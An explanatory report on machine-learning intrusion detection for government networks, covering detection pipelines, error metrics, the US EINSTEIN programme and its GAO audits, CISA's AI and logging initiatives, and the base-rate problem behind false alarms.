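# Machine-learning intrusion detection in government networks: false alarms, evasion and automatic response

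## What does an intrusion detector do, and what does machine learning add?

An intrusion detection system is software or hardware that monitors activity on a network or a computer and raises an alert when the activity looks like an attack. Organisations use these systems to notice intruders when firewalls and passwords fail, as they sometimes do. For decades most detectors worked from rules that experts wrote by hand. Many systems now include a learned detector, whose decision rule comes from fitting a model to data. The alerts go to people or, increasingly, to software that can disconnect a computer or cut off a connection without human approval. On a government network, a detector's mistake can therefore interrupt a public service.

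Much of the field's vocabulary comes from Scarfone and Mell's *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)* (2007), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Nobody has replaced the guide. According to NIST's catalogue page for it (2007), a draft revision never became final, and the comments on that draft no longer fitted current technologies and threats. The guide's concepts are less dated than its account of what products can do.

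### From packet to containment

Suppose a computer on the internet connects to the web server of an agency that pays housing benefits. The data travel in packets, small blocks that each carry a header (the addresses of sender and receiver, the ports that identify the service, and the protocol) and a payload, which is the content. At the edge of the agency's network, a switch copies every packet to a sensor. Software groups packets that share the same addresses, ports and protocol, and writes a flow record for each group. The record for this connection contains the outside computer's address, the web server's address and encrypted port, the start time (02:14), the duration (212 seconds), and the amount of data the outside computer sent (40 kilobytes) and received (38 megabytes), but not the content of that data.

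Flow records deliberately omit the content of network traffic. *Deep Learning for Contextualized NetFlow-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (El Mahdaouy, Oualil and colleagues, 2026) attributes their spread to privacy rules, the speed of modern links, and encryption, which hides the content anyway.

A learned detector takes numbers as input, so another program computes statistics from the flow, such as the average packet size and the gaps between packets. In *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection*, Apurba, Hasan and colleagues (2026) used a tool that produces 83 such values. They dropped six that only identify the flow, including the addresses and the time, leaving 77. A model that keeps the addresses can perform well by memorising which machines attacked in the training data. The model uses these values to compute a score, say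 0.91 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the agency has set its threshold at 0.9, the detector raises an alert.

The alert goes to a security information and event management (SIEM) system, which gathers logs and alerts in one place and correlates them. In the benefits agency, the SIEM might place the alert beside the web server's log and a failed login from the same address an hour earlier. It can only correlate what reaches it. *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms*, guidance the Australian government published in 2025 for public bodies and critical infrastructure, gives the example of an organisation that collects logs from only ten of its twelve directory servers and so has a blind spot at the other two.

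Traditionally, the alert then goes to the security operations centre (SOC), the team that investigates alerts and responds to them. UKAuthority's *NCSC updates guidance on security operations centres* reports British government guidance that the SOC's job is to limit the damage from attacks that get past the other controls. According to *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026), tier 1 analysts usually make the first check, tier 2 analysts investigate incidents, and tier 3 analysts hunt for hidden intruders and do forensic work. In this example, the tier 1 analyst opens the server log, then closes the alert if the visitor downloaded a public statistical archive or escalates it if the visitor downloaded applicants' files.

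Containment may follow. This is an action that limits the intruder, such as blocking the outside address, isolating the server or disabling an account. An analyst can order it manually, or SOAR (security orchestration, automation and response) software can carry it out by running a playbook, a prepared list of steps for a given kind of alert. The Australian guidance states that playbooks do not replace human responders and warns that a badly configured SOAR can treat ordinary behaviour as an incident and disrupt services.

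### Where the detector sits

The sensor in this example is network-based. One such sensor can cover hundreds or thousands of machines, but it can examine only their traffic. A host-based detector runs on a single computer and can examine its processes, files and logs, as well as content before encryption or after decryption. On the server, it could identify the file that was sent as the 38 megabytes the network sensor couldn't read.

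The modern host-based product is endpoint detection and response (EDR). *Improving Detection of Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities and Incidents on Federal Government Systems* (Young, 2021), the White House memorandum that told US agencies to adopt EDR, defines it as continuous monitoring and collection of data from endpoints (workstations, phones, servers) together with rules-based automated response and analysis. The definition includes response, and an EDR agent can usually take its own machine off the network. The drawback is that the agency has to install and maintain an agent on every machine it wants to protect. Scarfone and Mell advised most organisations to use both host-based and network-based detectors.

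Detection also differs from prevention, and on a network the difference is largely in how the sensor is connected. A passive sensor receives a copy of the traffic. Its false alarms waste analysts' time but don't interrupt connections. It can't reliably stop an attack, because the original packets are already on their way. An inline sensor sits in the path of the traffic, so it can drop the packets it flags. A system that does this is called an intrusion prevention system. Both kinds of system may run the same detection software, and administrators can usually turn a prevention system back into a detector by switching off the blocking.

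### Signatures, anomalies and labelled examples

Signature detection matches activity against stored patterns of known attacks. *RuleAutoPilot* (Ur Rehman, Piplai and Kantarcioglu, 2026) includes a typical signature for Suricata, a widely used open-source detection engine. The signature checks DNS queries, the lookups that turn a name into a network address, as they leave the monitored network. It raises an alert if the name ends in a specific domain that analysts have tied to a malware family's control server. An accidental match is unlikely, and the analyst who gets the alert can tell at once what triggered it.

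But if attackers move to a new domain, the rule misses them until somebody updates it. Scarfone and Mell give the example of a signature for a malicious attachment called "freepics.exe", which does not match "freepics2.exe". A broader pattern catches more variants but also flags more harmless traffic. Some signatures can now take earlier events into account, although Scarfone and Mell wrote that they could not. One public Suricata rule, for example, fires only when a single internal machine opens at least 70 connections to a certain port within 60 seconds. Encryption is harder to overcome. Ur Rehman and colleagues counted 13,645 rules that a leading free collection had published over two years, and 64% of them need readable content, which encryption hides.

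Anomaly detection builds a model of normal traffic and flags departures from it. The model is learned from the network's own past traffic, typically days or weeks of it, and needs no examples of attacks. It may be a simple statistic, such as web traffic's 13% share of the load in working hours, in which case a much larger share raises an alert. It may also be a neural network that learns to compress and reconstruct ordinary traffic and gives a high score to any flow it reconstructs badly. Either can catch an attack that nobody has seen before. In the benefits agency, 38 megabytes leaving at two in the morning might well stand out.

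Harmless activity can also look unusual to an anomaly detector. Scarfone and Mell describe a maintenance job that moves large files once a month. If the job did not run during the training period, it triggers an alert when it does run, because the detector measures only whether activity is unusual, not whether it is malicious. The detector can also miss real attacks, because the activity of an intruder who was already present during training becomes part of the normal profile. Analysts may also struggle to work out what caused an alert.

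Supervised classification needs examples of both harmless flows and attacks, labelled by someone. Training searches for a rule that separates the two. In a decision tree, the rule is a chain of yes-or-no tests on the flow's statistics, and popular methods such as random forests and XGBoost combine hundreds of trees. The detector can catch a variant of a known attack that no signature matches, if the variant's traffic resembles the training examples. It tends to fail on attacks unlike any in the training set, and on types with very few examples. For example, Apurba and colleagues worked with a public dataset of 3.5 million flows in which only 246 belonged to worms. Accuracy also declines as normal traffic or attacks change over time, which is called drift.

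Machine learning adds a way to weigh dozens of weak clues at once, including clues that survive encryption, without an expert having to specify the combination. It does not reveal anyone's purpose, since a large download by a researcher and one by a thief can produce nearly the same 77 numbers. El Mahdaouy and colleagues also object that most research has the detector classify each flow by itself, while a real intrusion leaves traces across many flows and several machines, over minutes or days. They survey models that use sequences of flows or the pattern of which machines communicate with each other, and conclude that such context can help, though the size of the gain depends heavily on how strictly researchers test it.

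### Counting the errors

Every event a detector examines has one of four outcomes. The table uses invented counts for 1,000 connections, 100 of which are attacks.

| | Attack | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| **Alert** | True positive: 80 | False positive: 45 |
| **No alert** | False negative: 20 | True negative: 855 |

Three measures follow from these counts:

- Recall is the share of attacks that the detector flags: 80 / (80 + 20) = 80%.
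- The false positive rate is the share of harmless events that it flags: 45 / (45 + 855) = 5%.
- Precision is the share of alerts that concern a real attack: 80 / (80 + 45) = 64%.

It is easy to confuse the share of harmless connections that cause an alert, here 5%, with the share of alerts that are false, here 36%. Precision, unlike the other two measures, depends on how rare attacks are, and on a real network they are far rarer than one in ten. Definitions also vary between papers, so readers need to know what a quoted rate is a share of. Ndichu and colleagues, who study how alerts are sorted after detection, define the false positive rate as the share of harmless *alerts* that an analyst wrongly judges malicious.

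Accuracy, the share of all events that a detector gets right, is nearly useless here. In the dataset Apurba and colleagues used, 97.47% of flows are harmless, so a program that never raises an alert is 97.47% accurate. The neural network they trained for comparison did in fact label every flow harmless. Researchers therefore often report F1, which combines precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) and comes to 0.71 in the table. Macro-F1 averages the F1 of each class of traffic, so a rare attack type counts as much as harmless traffic.

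If the threshold is lowered from 0.9 to 0.7, the detector catches more attacks but also flags more harmless connections. Scarfone and Mell observed that many organisations accept extra false positives in order to miss fewer attacks, although analysts then spend more time checking alerts. This trade-off makes sense while a false positive takes only analysts' time, but it needs to be reconsidered once the same alert can disconnect a server.

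### Where language models enter

Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, are now used at several points in this pipeline, and they work better at some than at others. They have not yet proved useful as plain detectors. Apurba and colleagues turned flow statistics into text and had a language model classify them using similar past cases. It reached a macro-F1 of 0.270, against 0.678 for XGBoost on the same 499 flows. They used a small model, Mistral-7B, so the gap is weak evidence about the strongest current models. But a tree-based classifier also needs far less computing power to process millions of flows a day.

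Language models are better suited to writing signatures. The system that Ur Rehman and colleagues built takes recorded malware traffic, removes familiar background flows and has a model draft Suricata rules. It then loads each rule into Suricata, tests it on the malware recording and on harmless recordings, and returns failures for repair. Over 1,296 recordings, this checking raised F1, which measures agreement with the flows that expert-written rules would flag, from 0.443 to 0.539. It also cut the false positive rate on the harmless recordings from 0.128% to 0.006%. With Claude Opus 5 as the model, F1 reached 0.656 on a subset of 200 recordings, which is useful but still some way short of matching what the experts' rules flag.

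In *Beyond the Syntax*, Di Filippo, Palma and colleagues (2026) showed model-written rules to ten specialists, who found them correct in form but only partly fit to deploy, with faulty logic in 12% of cases. The specialists wanted to use the models for drafting and checking, under supervision. The study is small, with ten people and a set of openly available models, but it reports that a valid rule can still be not specific enough, which a syntax checker cannot catch.

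Models also sort alerts. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) describes the most realistic version of this task, in which an agent starts from one alert, searches a live SIEM for evidence and decides whether to close or escalate the alert, as a tier 1 analyst would. *Cybersecurity Detection Classification with Reasoning-enabled Language Models* (2026) reports that in nearly all earlier systems, the model only labels an alert directly or writes up another detector's verdict. The write-up is readable but gives the analyst no new evidence that the alert is true.

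Finally, models propose responses or supply input to the software that chooses them. In the design by Apurba and colleagues, a model writes an incident report, and a fixed playbook uses it to choose a response. The playbook blocks the traffic for an exploit, slows it for a flood of requests, and only logs it for a scan. A person can override any step. The researchers tested only the detection stage, so how well the reports and responses work is still unknown.

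### What sets government networks apart

All of this applies equally to a bank, but some conditions weigh more heavily on governments. People who depend on a benefits office or a court registry cannot go elsewhere when its server goes offline, so a false positive that triggers containment does more harm. Many agencies also keep old systems in service, and some of these cannot run a current EDR agent, so the network sensor may be the only one covering them.

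A government also consists of many organisations. Young's memorandum had to require agencies to give the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend US civilian networks, access to their EDR systems, and it did not cover the Defense Department or the intelligence agencies. Shared sensors, such as the US EINSTEIN system, address part of the problem, but normal traffic at a weather service is very different from normal traffic at a tax office, so a model of one may work poorly for the other.

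Government networks also face different intruders, including state-backed groups that can be patient and prepare for a particular target. In the Volt Typhoon campaign, which the US government attributes to China, the intruders altered or deleted log data to keep their access, as the executive edition of *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025) notes. Such groups often use administrative tools already on a machine. Signatures then have no malware to match, and an anomaly detector may mistake the activity for a system administrator's ordinary work.

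The last difficulty is getting data. Network logs show what citizens and officials do online, and Young required agencies to keep their EDR systems consistent with privacy and statistical law. An agency therefore cannot simply give its traffic to a vendor or university to train or test a detector. Researchers use public datasets instead, in which much of the attack traffic is staged and the harmless traffic comes from networks other than the agency's.

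## What have governments deployed, and what did auditors find?

Since 2003 the United States has used shared sensors to watch the traffic between its civilian agencies and the internet. The programme is officially called the National Cybersecurity Protection System, but most people call it EINSTEIN. Government auditors examined it in 2016 and 2018 and published most of what they found. EINSTEIN has relied on signatures for most of its history. Machine learning was added late, and CISA's own list of projects puts that work at its first stage. Canada, Britain and other countries run their own sensors, and the American findings may not apply to them.

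### Three generations of EINSTEIN

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which CISA is now part of, built the system in three steps.

| Generation | Start | Function | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EINSTEIN 1 | 2003 | Keeps flow records of traffic between agencies and the internet | Running, according to CISA |
| EINSTEIN 2 | 2009 | Raised an alert when traffic matched a signature | Retired in 2024 |
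| EINSTEIN 3 Accelerated | 2013 | Blocked traffic that matched known signs of an attack | Retired in 2024 |

The start dates come from *Information Security* (2016), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal programmes for Congress. CISA lists the retirements on its EINSTEIN page.

By the time of the audit, 228 detection sensors fed the system. When an EINSTEIN 2 signature matched, the alert went to analysts at US-CERT, the DHS incident response team, who notified the agency by e-mail. The alert therefore passed through a person before anyone acted on it.

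EINSTEIN 3 Accelerated acted without that step. DHS first planned to install its own equipment at internet service providers and check every type of traffic against classified indicators (addresses, domains, file characteristics and other traces of known attackers). In May 2012 it dropped that design as too expensive and instead gave the indicators to the providers and paid them to block malicious traffic. At first the blocking covered only two kinds of traffic. One service filtered incoming e-mail. The other, DNS sinkholing, answered a computer's lookup of a known malicious domain with the address of a safe server, so that malware could not reach its controller.

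Civilian agencies' many separate internet connections made this costly. Grant Schneider, a former federal chief information security officer, told Federal News Network that the Defense Department has ten internet access points where it can place defensive equipment, while every civilian agency has several connections of its own. The blocking therefore had to happen at the service providers, each of which had to build secure rooms to handle classified material. DHS had spent over $1.2 billion on the whole system by the end of fiscal 2014 and expected the total to reach about $5.7 billion by 2018. Lawmakers later questioned the roughly $6 billion investment, according to Federal News Network's *CISA lays out post-EINSTEIN future* (2023).

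### What the 2016 audit examined

From June 2014 to January 2016, GAO's auditors compared EINSTEIN's functions with federal guidance, including Scarfone and Mell's guide, and asked DHS for evidence of what its signatures covered. They also interviewed security staff at five agencies, including the Department of Energy and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. They chose the five to cover a range from many notifications to few. They did not stage attacks against the sensors.

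GAO found that EINSTEIN detected intrusions by signature only. DHS held more than 9,000 signatures and had about 2,300 active at any time. The system had no model of normal behaviour to compare traffic with, so it could not flag an attack that nobody had yet described. DHS officials replied that they had always intended EINSTEIN to be a signature system, and that it provided a baseline while each agency was responsible for its own security.

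However, many agencies already had commercial signature detectors, and DHS officials acknowledged that those products probably ran more signatures than EINSTEIN did, so EINSTEIN may have added little for them. It mattered more to agencies without a robust detector of their own, and officials said some relied on it for that reason.

GAO recommended that DHS study whether EINSTEIN could also detect departures from normal traffic. It based the recommendation on the published guidance, since no one had tested such a detector on EINSTEIN's traffic for the audit. The sensor software was also an obstacle, because it did not allow custom rules at individual sites and every agency got the same signatures. Shared signatures are acceptable because a malicious domain is malicious everywhere, but an anomaly detector would have had to learn each agency's traffic separately.

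The auditors then checked how much the signatures covered. For ten common vulnerabilities from 2014 in client and server software, DHS could show reasonable coverage for one, partial coverage for seven and no coverage for two. It did better on twelve advanced persistent threats, which are skilled, well-funded intruders who pursue a target over a long time. GAO judged coverage reasonable for eight of them and partial for four.

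GAO found that EINSTEIN had signatures for 29 (6%) of the 489 vulnerabilities published in 2014 for five programs that run on users' computers: Adobe Acrobat, Flash, Internet Explorer, Java and Microsoft Office. The 6% is the share of known flaws with signatures, not the share of attacks detected (recall), and attackers use some flaws constantly and others never. Coverage ranged from 1.2% for one program to 80% for another, so the average depends heavily on which programs had the most published flaws. DHS accepted the analysis but objected that EINSTEIN was never meant to cover everything, since its purpose was to catch state-backed attackers, who often use flaws with no public entry. That is a fair objection to the 6% figure, but it does not explain why a third of the advanced threats had only partial coverage.

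EINSTEIN had no signatures for threats in some types of traffic, partly because DHS did not know in detail what its customer agencies sent and received. Four of the five agencies also said that some of their traffic never reached a detection sensor. The causes included sensors without enough capacity, direct links to business partners, and backup circuits that agencies rarely used.

Automatic blocking had spread much less than detection. All 23 large civilian agencies sent at least some traffic to the detection sensors, but only 5 received any blocking service, although 16 had signed the necessary agreement with DHS. Some service providers were not ready, and one agency wondered whether the laws protecting its sensitive data allowed it to take part. DHS staff also said agencies generally worried that blocking would interfere with essential applications such as e-mail.

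### Counting activity instead of accuracy

The closest thing to an error rate in the audit comes from the notifications. DHS had evidence of sending 74 of them to the five agencies in fiscal 2014, and the agencies acknowledged receiving 56. The agencies classed those 56 as follows:

| Agencies' judgement | Notifications |
|---|---|
| Timely and useful | 31 |
| Not timely or useful | 10 |
| False positive | 7 |
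| Unrelated to an EINSTEIN detection | 7 |
| Apparent duplicate | 1 |

Excluding the seven unrelated notices, 7 of 49 were false, or one in seven. US-CERT analysts had already sorted through the sensors' alerts and e-mailed the agencies only about those they thought worth reporting, so the rate is less impressive than it would be for raw alerts. It reflects the combined work of sensors and analysts at five agencies, and the agencies decided what counted as false. It does not measure how many attacks the sensors missed.

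DHS often did not receive feedback that might have improved the estimate. It asked for feedback on 36 of the 56 notifications, and agencies said they had replied to 15 of those requests. Two agencies said that the position of the sensors on their networks made it hard to tell what a notification was about. They suggested giving US-CERT their network diagrams, and DHS agreed that this would help.

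In its performance measures, DHS reported that its detection sensors monitored 88.5% of the 23 agencies' internet traffic, that it had identified 297 incidents in the year, and that it had notified the affected agency within 30 minutes in 87.2% of them. GAO objected that these figures describe only coverage and speed. The average notification took 18 minutes, and a false one sent that quickly would improve the score as much as a true one. The speed measure also counted 24 notifications concerning the five agencies, and DHS could not show that it had sent 12 of them.

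The measure for blocking was even weaker. It gave the percentage of *known* malicious traffic that the system stopped. DHS paired every indicator with a countermeasure, so the measure mostly recorded whether the countermeasure switched on. It excluded attacks that had no indicator. DHS agreed with GAO's criticism and said it was retiring the measure.

The same problem affects any government's count of blocked events. If a ministry announces that its defences blocked a million connections last month, one automated scanner retrying all month could account for most of them. The total includes any harmless connections blocked by mistake and leaves out every attack that got through. Estimating precision would require checking a sample of the blocked connections. Recall is harder to estimate because it would require an independent way to find the attacks that the system missed, such as a staged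 intrusion.

### Follow-up and retirement

GAO's *Information Security* (2018), a follow-up that Congress required by law, found that adoption had improved a good deal. All 23 agencies had DNS sinkholing by September 2017, and 15 had fully adopted e-mail filtering. But officials at 13 agencies said some of their external traffic still bypassed the sensors, and one agency put its share at 20%.

DHS had also concluded that EINSTEIN could detect departures from normal traffic, and officials said they were putting into operation a function meant to find attacks that signatures missed. EINSTEIN could also scan traffic that used IPv6, the newer internet addressing system. But DHS judged it infeasible to scan encrypted traffic or traffic from industrial control systems. The encryption limit is more serious for a perimeter sensor because most published signatures need content that encryption hides.

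GAO has since marked all nine of its 2016 recommendations as implemented, but the one on anomaly detection asked DHS only to determine whether it was feasible. GAO closed that recommendation once DHS had done so, so the closure does not show that anyone built a working anomaly detector. GAO also closed the recommendation on measuring effectiveness, after DHS adopted new measures in 2019. GAO's example is the time DHS takes to gather and correlate detected events, which is again a measure of speed.

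One recommendation from 2018 remains open. The law required the federal chief information officer's report to Congress to compare the costs and benefits of EINSTEIN's capabilities with those of commercial tools, but the report omitted the comparison. According to GAO, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) had still not provided enough evidence to close the recommendation as of March 2026, by which time CISA had retired two of EINSTEIN's three generations.

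The SolarWinds campaign of 2020 did much to discredit the EINSTEIN sensors. Intruders reached federal agencies through software from a trusted supplier, and no signature existed for what they did. Two years earlier, the Congressional Research Service had pointed out that EINSTEIN could recognise only malicious traffic it had encountered before. CISA officials told critics in Congress that the system was not designed to stop a novel attack through a supplier. Federal News Network also reports that the DHS inspector general concluded in 2023 that the breach showed CISA needed to significantly improve how it sees networks and identifies threats.

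CISA began with the blocking services. In late 2023 it told agencies in an e-mail, which Federal News Network obtained, that it would switch off sinkholing and e-mail filtering on 22 December. Nearly all civilian agencies had moved to Protective DNS, a commercial service that blocks malicious domains. CISA had also compared its own e-mail filter with products agencies could buy, and concluded that the classified indicators brought no "appreciable security benefits compared to commercial solutions". This finding, from the filter's own operator, weakens the main argument for a government-run filter, which was its use of secret intelligence. The quoted parts of the e-mail contain no numbers, so outsiders cannot judge how close the comparison was.

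CISA said at the time that it would keep EINSTEIN 2, but it retired those signature sensors too before the end of 2024. Another CISA page, *National Cybersecurity Protection System*, still describes EINSTEIN as signature-based detection. Only EINSTEIN 1, the oldest part, remains. CISA uses its flow records to look for suspicious activity and reconstruct confirmed incidents, but cautions agencies not to treat it as their only or primary detector.

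The future of the National Cybersecurity Protection System is uncertain. The president's budget proposal for fiscal 2027 gives it no operating money, according to AFCEA's *U.S. Administration Proposes $707 Million Cut in CISA Programs*. In August 2026 OMB (2026) approved $0 for one of the programme's equipment budget lines. This does not prove that CISA has stopped recording flows. In 2023 CISA planned to move EINSTEIN's core infrastructure and analytics into a new programme, the Cyber Analytics and Data System, which combines data from several sources so that analysts need not switch between tools. The president's proposal would cut that system by 55%, as Cybersecurity Dive reported. Congress has the final decision on funding for both programmes.

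### Machine learning on federal sensor data

EINSTEIN's surviving flow records are the kind of data many learned detectors use. CISA lists two relevant projects in its public catalogue of AI uses, one for EINSTEIN data and one for log data, and describes them in nearly identical terms. Analysts receive terabytes of data a day, more than hand-written alerts and off-the-shelf correlation can fully cover, so a model refines existing alerts and produces additional ones from combined data. In the catalogue, CISA names the technique only as "machine learning" and does not state what the models learned from, how often they are wrong, or how many alerts they add to an analyst's day.

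CISA lists both projects at the "Initiation" stage, the start of a system's development, although it describes them in the present tense and refers to analysts who use them. A third project, also at initiation, would detect anomalies for CyberSentry, a programme that places sensors on the networks of critical infrastructure companies. Only two entries in the catalogue have reached operation, and neither detects intrusions. One scores the reliability of threat information that organisations share with CISA, and the other looks for personal data in those submissions so that a person can remove it.

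These labels may be inaccurate. The catalogue page is undated, and inventories can lag behind practice. FedScoop describes a translation tool at Immigration and Customs Enforcement that ran for a year before the public DHS inventory listed it as deployed. Inventories can also overstate the use of AI. GAO found in its 2024 review that one of the two cybersecurity uses DHS had listed as AI was not AI. CISA's models may therefore be past the "Initiation" stage, or simpler than the "machine learning" label implies.

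Network detection is a small part of what DHS does with AI, so it gets little public scrutiny, and the department's 2025 AI inventory has drawn attention mostly for other reasons. Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026) reports that Customs and Border Protection listed 83 uses and Immigration and Customs Enforcement 51, together more than half of the department's total.

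CISA's public pages on EINSTEIN and on its AI projects contain neither a false positive rate nor a recall figure. The auditors reported the seven false notifications of 2014. Measured error rates are available only from experiments, such as the US Navy's tests of commercial products.

### From the perimeter to the endpoint

While EINSTEIN shrank, CISA put more of its effort into EDR. An agent on each computer gets round encryption, and it can also catch an intruder who moves between two machines inside an agency, which a sensor at the internet gateway cannot. Young's 2021 memorandum gave CISA access to agencies' EDR systems, and *Securing Federal Networks*, published by CISA, describes the result as a "whole of government" threat hunting organisation. CISA's analysts can search many agencies for traces of the same intruder, using public and classified indicators.

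In June 2026 Matt House, who manages CISA's Continuous Diagnostics and Mitigation (CDM) programme, said the programme had "completed all of our efforts to support agencies deploying EDR capabilities" (MeriTalk, *CISA’s CDM Chief Cites Major Progress in EDR Deployment*). CDM supplies agencies with security tools and feeds data from them into a federal dashboard. A year earlier, GAO had criticised CISA for leaving key parts of this work unfinished.

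House declared CISA's support work complete, which does not mean that every federal computer has an agent. According to *What You Need to Know About the CrowdStrike and Tenable One* (2026), CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, was still extending its EDR coverage in March 2026. House also spoke of deployment and visibility, which do not measure detection any more than the 2014 figure of 88.5% for monitored traffic did.

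Commercial EDR products commonly include learned detectors, so this rollout has probably put more machine learning onto federal computers than CISA's own projects have. It has also changed who controls detection. DHS chose EINSTEIN's signatures and could tell GAO how many were active. EDR vendors train and update their own models, and an agency may know little about what changed between versions.

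### New rules for logs and a shared SIEM

Under a 2021 memorandum, M-21-31, agencies had to keep large quantities of log data. In May 2026 OMB replaced it, effective immediately, with M-26-14, *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility*. OMB, quoted by CyberScoop, said that keeping so much data "without clear utility" was neither feasible nor affordable for most agencies.

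M-26-14 requires agencies to organise their logging around two purposes. The first is continuous event monitoring, which means having the logs needed to watch a network in real time. The second is threat hunting, investigation, response and forensics, which means finding hidden intruders and reconstructing what they did. Each agency's chief information security officer must send CISA and OMB a new logging plan built on these purposes, according to Federal News Network's *OMB revamps cyber event logging requirements* (2026). The memorandum does not apply to the Defense Department's or the intelligence agencies' own systems.

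OMB also gives attackers' use of AI as a reason for the change, writing that automation and AI help intruders get in quickly, move between systems and stay undetected for a long time (Federal News Network, *‘Detect, understand, respond’ driving OMB, CISA’s latest cyber efforts*, 2026). In the same article, Michael Duffy, the acting federal chief information security officer, argued that what matters is how well agencies detect and respond, regardless of how much data they collect.

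That principle is hard to object to, but live monitoring and investigation need different logs. Live monitoring needs logs that arrive fast and are used at once. An investigation into an intruder who has been inside for a year needs old logs, and nobody knows in advance which ones. An agency would also use old logs to test a new learned detector on its own past traffic before trusting it with live alerts. Both uses of old logs therefore depend heavily on what agencies now decide to delete. OMB gave CISA 90 days to produce a reference architecture for logging, and one analyst asked CyberScoop how much harm the government might do by cancelling the old rules before the new ones were in place.

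Early in 2026, CISA also launched a SIEM service where civilian agencies can send the logs, as MeriTalk's *CISA Looks to Scale SIEM as a Service Across Federal Agencies* describes. Elastic supplies the technology through a contractor, ECS, and CISA hosts and runs the platform at no cost to the agencies. House said that CISA is designing it to meet the M-26-14 requirements from the start. The service is a considerable gain for small agencies that could never afford a good SIEM. It also lets CISA's threat hunters compare events across agencies in one format.

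The service is still new. Richard Grabowski, House's deputy, spoke of a "healthy backlog" of interested agencies and of hiring staff to connect them. He also said that 94 agencies already have more than 115 Elastic deployments under CDM, and that CISA would like to win these agencies as customers for the SIEM service. Later phases may add agentic AI (models that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision) and perhaps security operations centre services that CISA would arrange for agencies.

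## Why are most alerts false even when a detector is accurate?

Harmless events outnumber attacks so heavily that even if a detector wrongly flags only a tiny fraction of them, false alerts can outnumber true ones. Even if CISA published a false positive rate for EINSTEIN, an agency could not work out how many of its alerts are true without also knowing the base rate, the share of all events that are attacks.

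### From error rates to precision

Suppose N events reach a detector in a day and a share b of them are attacks. Call the recall r and the false positive rate f. The detector raises N × b × r true alerts and N × (1 − b) × f false ones. In the formula for precision, N cancels out:

precision = (b × r) / (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

This is Bayes' rule, a theorem for reversing a conditional probability. Recall is the probability of an alert given an attack, but an analyst looking at an alert wants the probability of an attack given the alert. Dividing true alerts by false ones gives a simpler form:

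true alerts / false alerts = b / (1 − b) × r / f

A vendor can improve r / f, which describes the detector, but not b / (1 − b), which describes the network it monitors.

Suppose a network carries 10 million flows a day, 100 of them malicious, and its detector has 99% recall and a false positive rate of 0.1%. The detector catches 99 of the malicious flows but also flags 0.1% of the 9,999,900 benign ones, producing about 10,000 false alerts. Its precision, the share of alerts that are real, is 99 / 10,099, or just under 1%. At ten minutes an alert, reviewing them all takes about 1,680 analyst-hours a day, a full eight-hour shift for 210 people.

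Better recall would hardly help, since perfect recall would add one true alert. Only a lower false positive rate changes the picture:

| False positive rate | False alerts a day | Precision | Analyst-hours a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | 1% | 1,680 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 9% | 183 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 50% | 33 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 10 | 91% | 18 |

Half the alerts are true when f is about equal to b × r, here roughly 1 in 100,000. (The table keeps recall at 99% throughout, which is generous, because a stricter threshold normally misses more attacks.)

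The ten minutes per alert is an assumption, and real figures vary widely. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, used 12 alerts an hour, or five minutes each. Ho, Sharma and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Credential Spearphishing Attacks in Enterprise Settings*, built an e-mail detector at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, which the US Department of Energy supports. It raised just under ten alerts a day, and one analyst could clear a month of them in 15 minutes, or about three seconds each. At that speed, one person could get through the 10,099 alerts in a long working day, but 99 in every 100 would still be false.

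### Axelsson's argument

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Stefan Axelsson, 2000) is the classic statement of the problem. The base-rate fallacy is the habit of ignoring how common something is overall when judging how likely it is in a particular case. Axelsson's example is a 99% accurate medical test for a disease that one person in 10,000 has. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, but most people guess far higher.

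Axelsson then imagined a small site with a few dozen computers and one security officer, who also has other duties. The computers write 1,000,000 audit records a day, each logging an action. Two intrusions happen each day and each leaves traces in ten records, so 20 of the million records are malicious. Even with perfect recall and a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000, only 66% of the alarms are real. If recall drops to 70%, precision falls by only eight points, to 58%.

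Suppose instead that the officer will accept 100 false alarms a day. Axelsson treats ten records as one event, which leaves 100,000 events a day, so the false positive rate is 1 in 1,000. At most two of the 102 alarms are then real, or about 2%. Axelsson concluded that a detector's ability to suppress false alarms limits its usefulness, and that people should compare false alarms with the number of intrusions they expect, not with the number of harmless events. Among detectors with published results at the time, the anomaly detectors missed the 1-in-100,000 target by a factor of ten or more, while the best signature detector came close.

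The argument also depends on how people respond to false alarms. Axelsson thought that an officer who sees mostly false alarms will start to ignore all alarms, even with enough time to check each one. No experiments on intrusion alarms existed then, so the claim rested on studies of power stations, paper mills and ships. Some later evidence supports it. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) describes earlier work in which people trained on alarms that were 52% real later judged a new set better than people trained on alarms that were 12% real. Both shares are far above 1%, so the experiment did not test the conditions in the worked example.

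Axelsson admitted that the base rate was a guess, and measured data suggest that it can be even lower. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Comprehensive, Multi-Source Cyber-Security Events* is a public dataset of 58 days of logs from the laboratory's network, including a staged attack. In *On Fair and Realistic Performance Evaluations for Graph-Based Lateral Movement Detectors*, a study from the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, Larroche (2026) extracted 369.6 million remote logins from this dataset. The dataset labels 702 of them as malicious, or one in about 526,000, which is about a tenth of the rate in Axelsson's example. The labels are incomplete and the attackers were hired testers, so this is not the natural rate of attacks.

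### What counts as one event?

The formula's result can change by orders of magnitude depending on what counts as an event. Erbacher counted packets. For 2.5 terabytes of incoming traffic a day and a detector that wrongly flags 0.37% of packets, he calculated about 443,000 false alarms an hour, enough to occupy nearly 37,000 analysts on every shift. His arithmetic is correct, but no SOC investigates packets one at a time, and he accepts that the problem is smaller for whole sessions.

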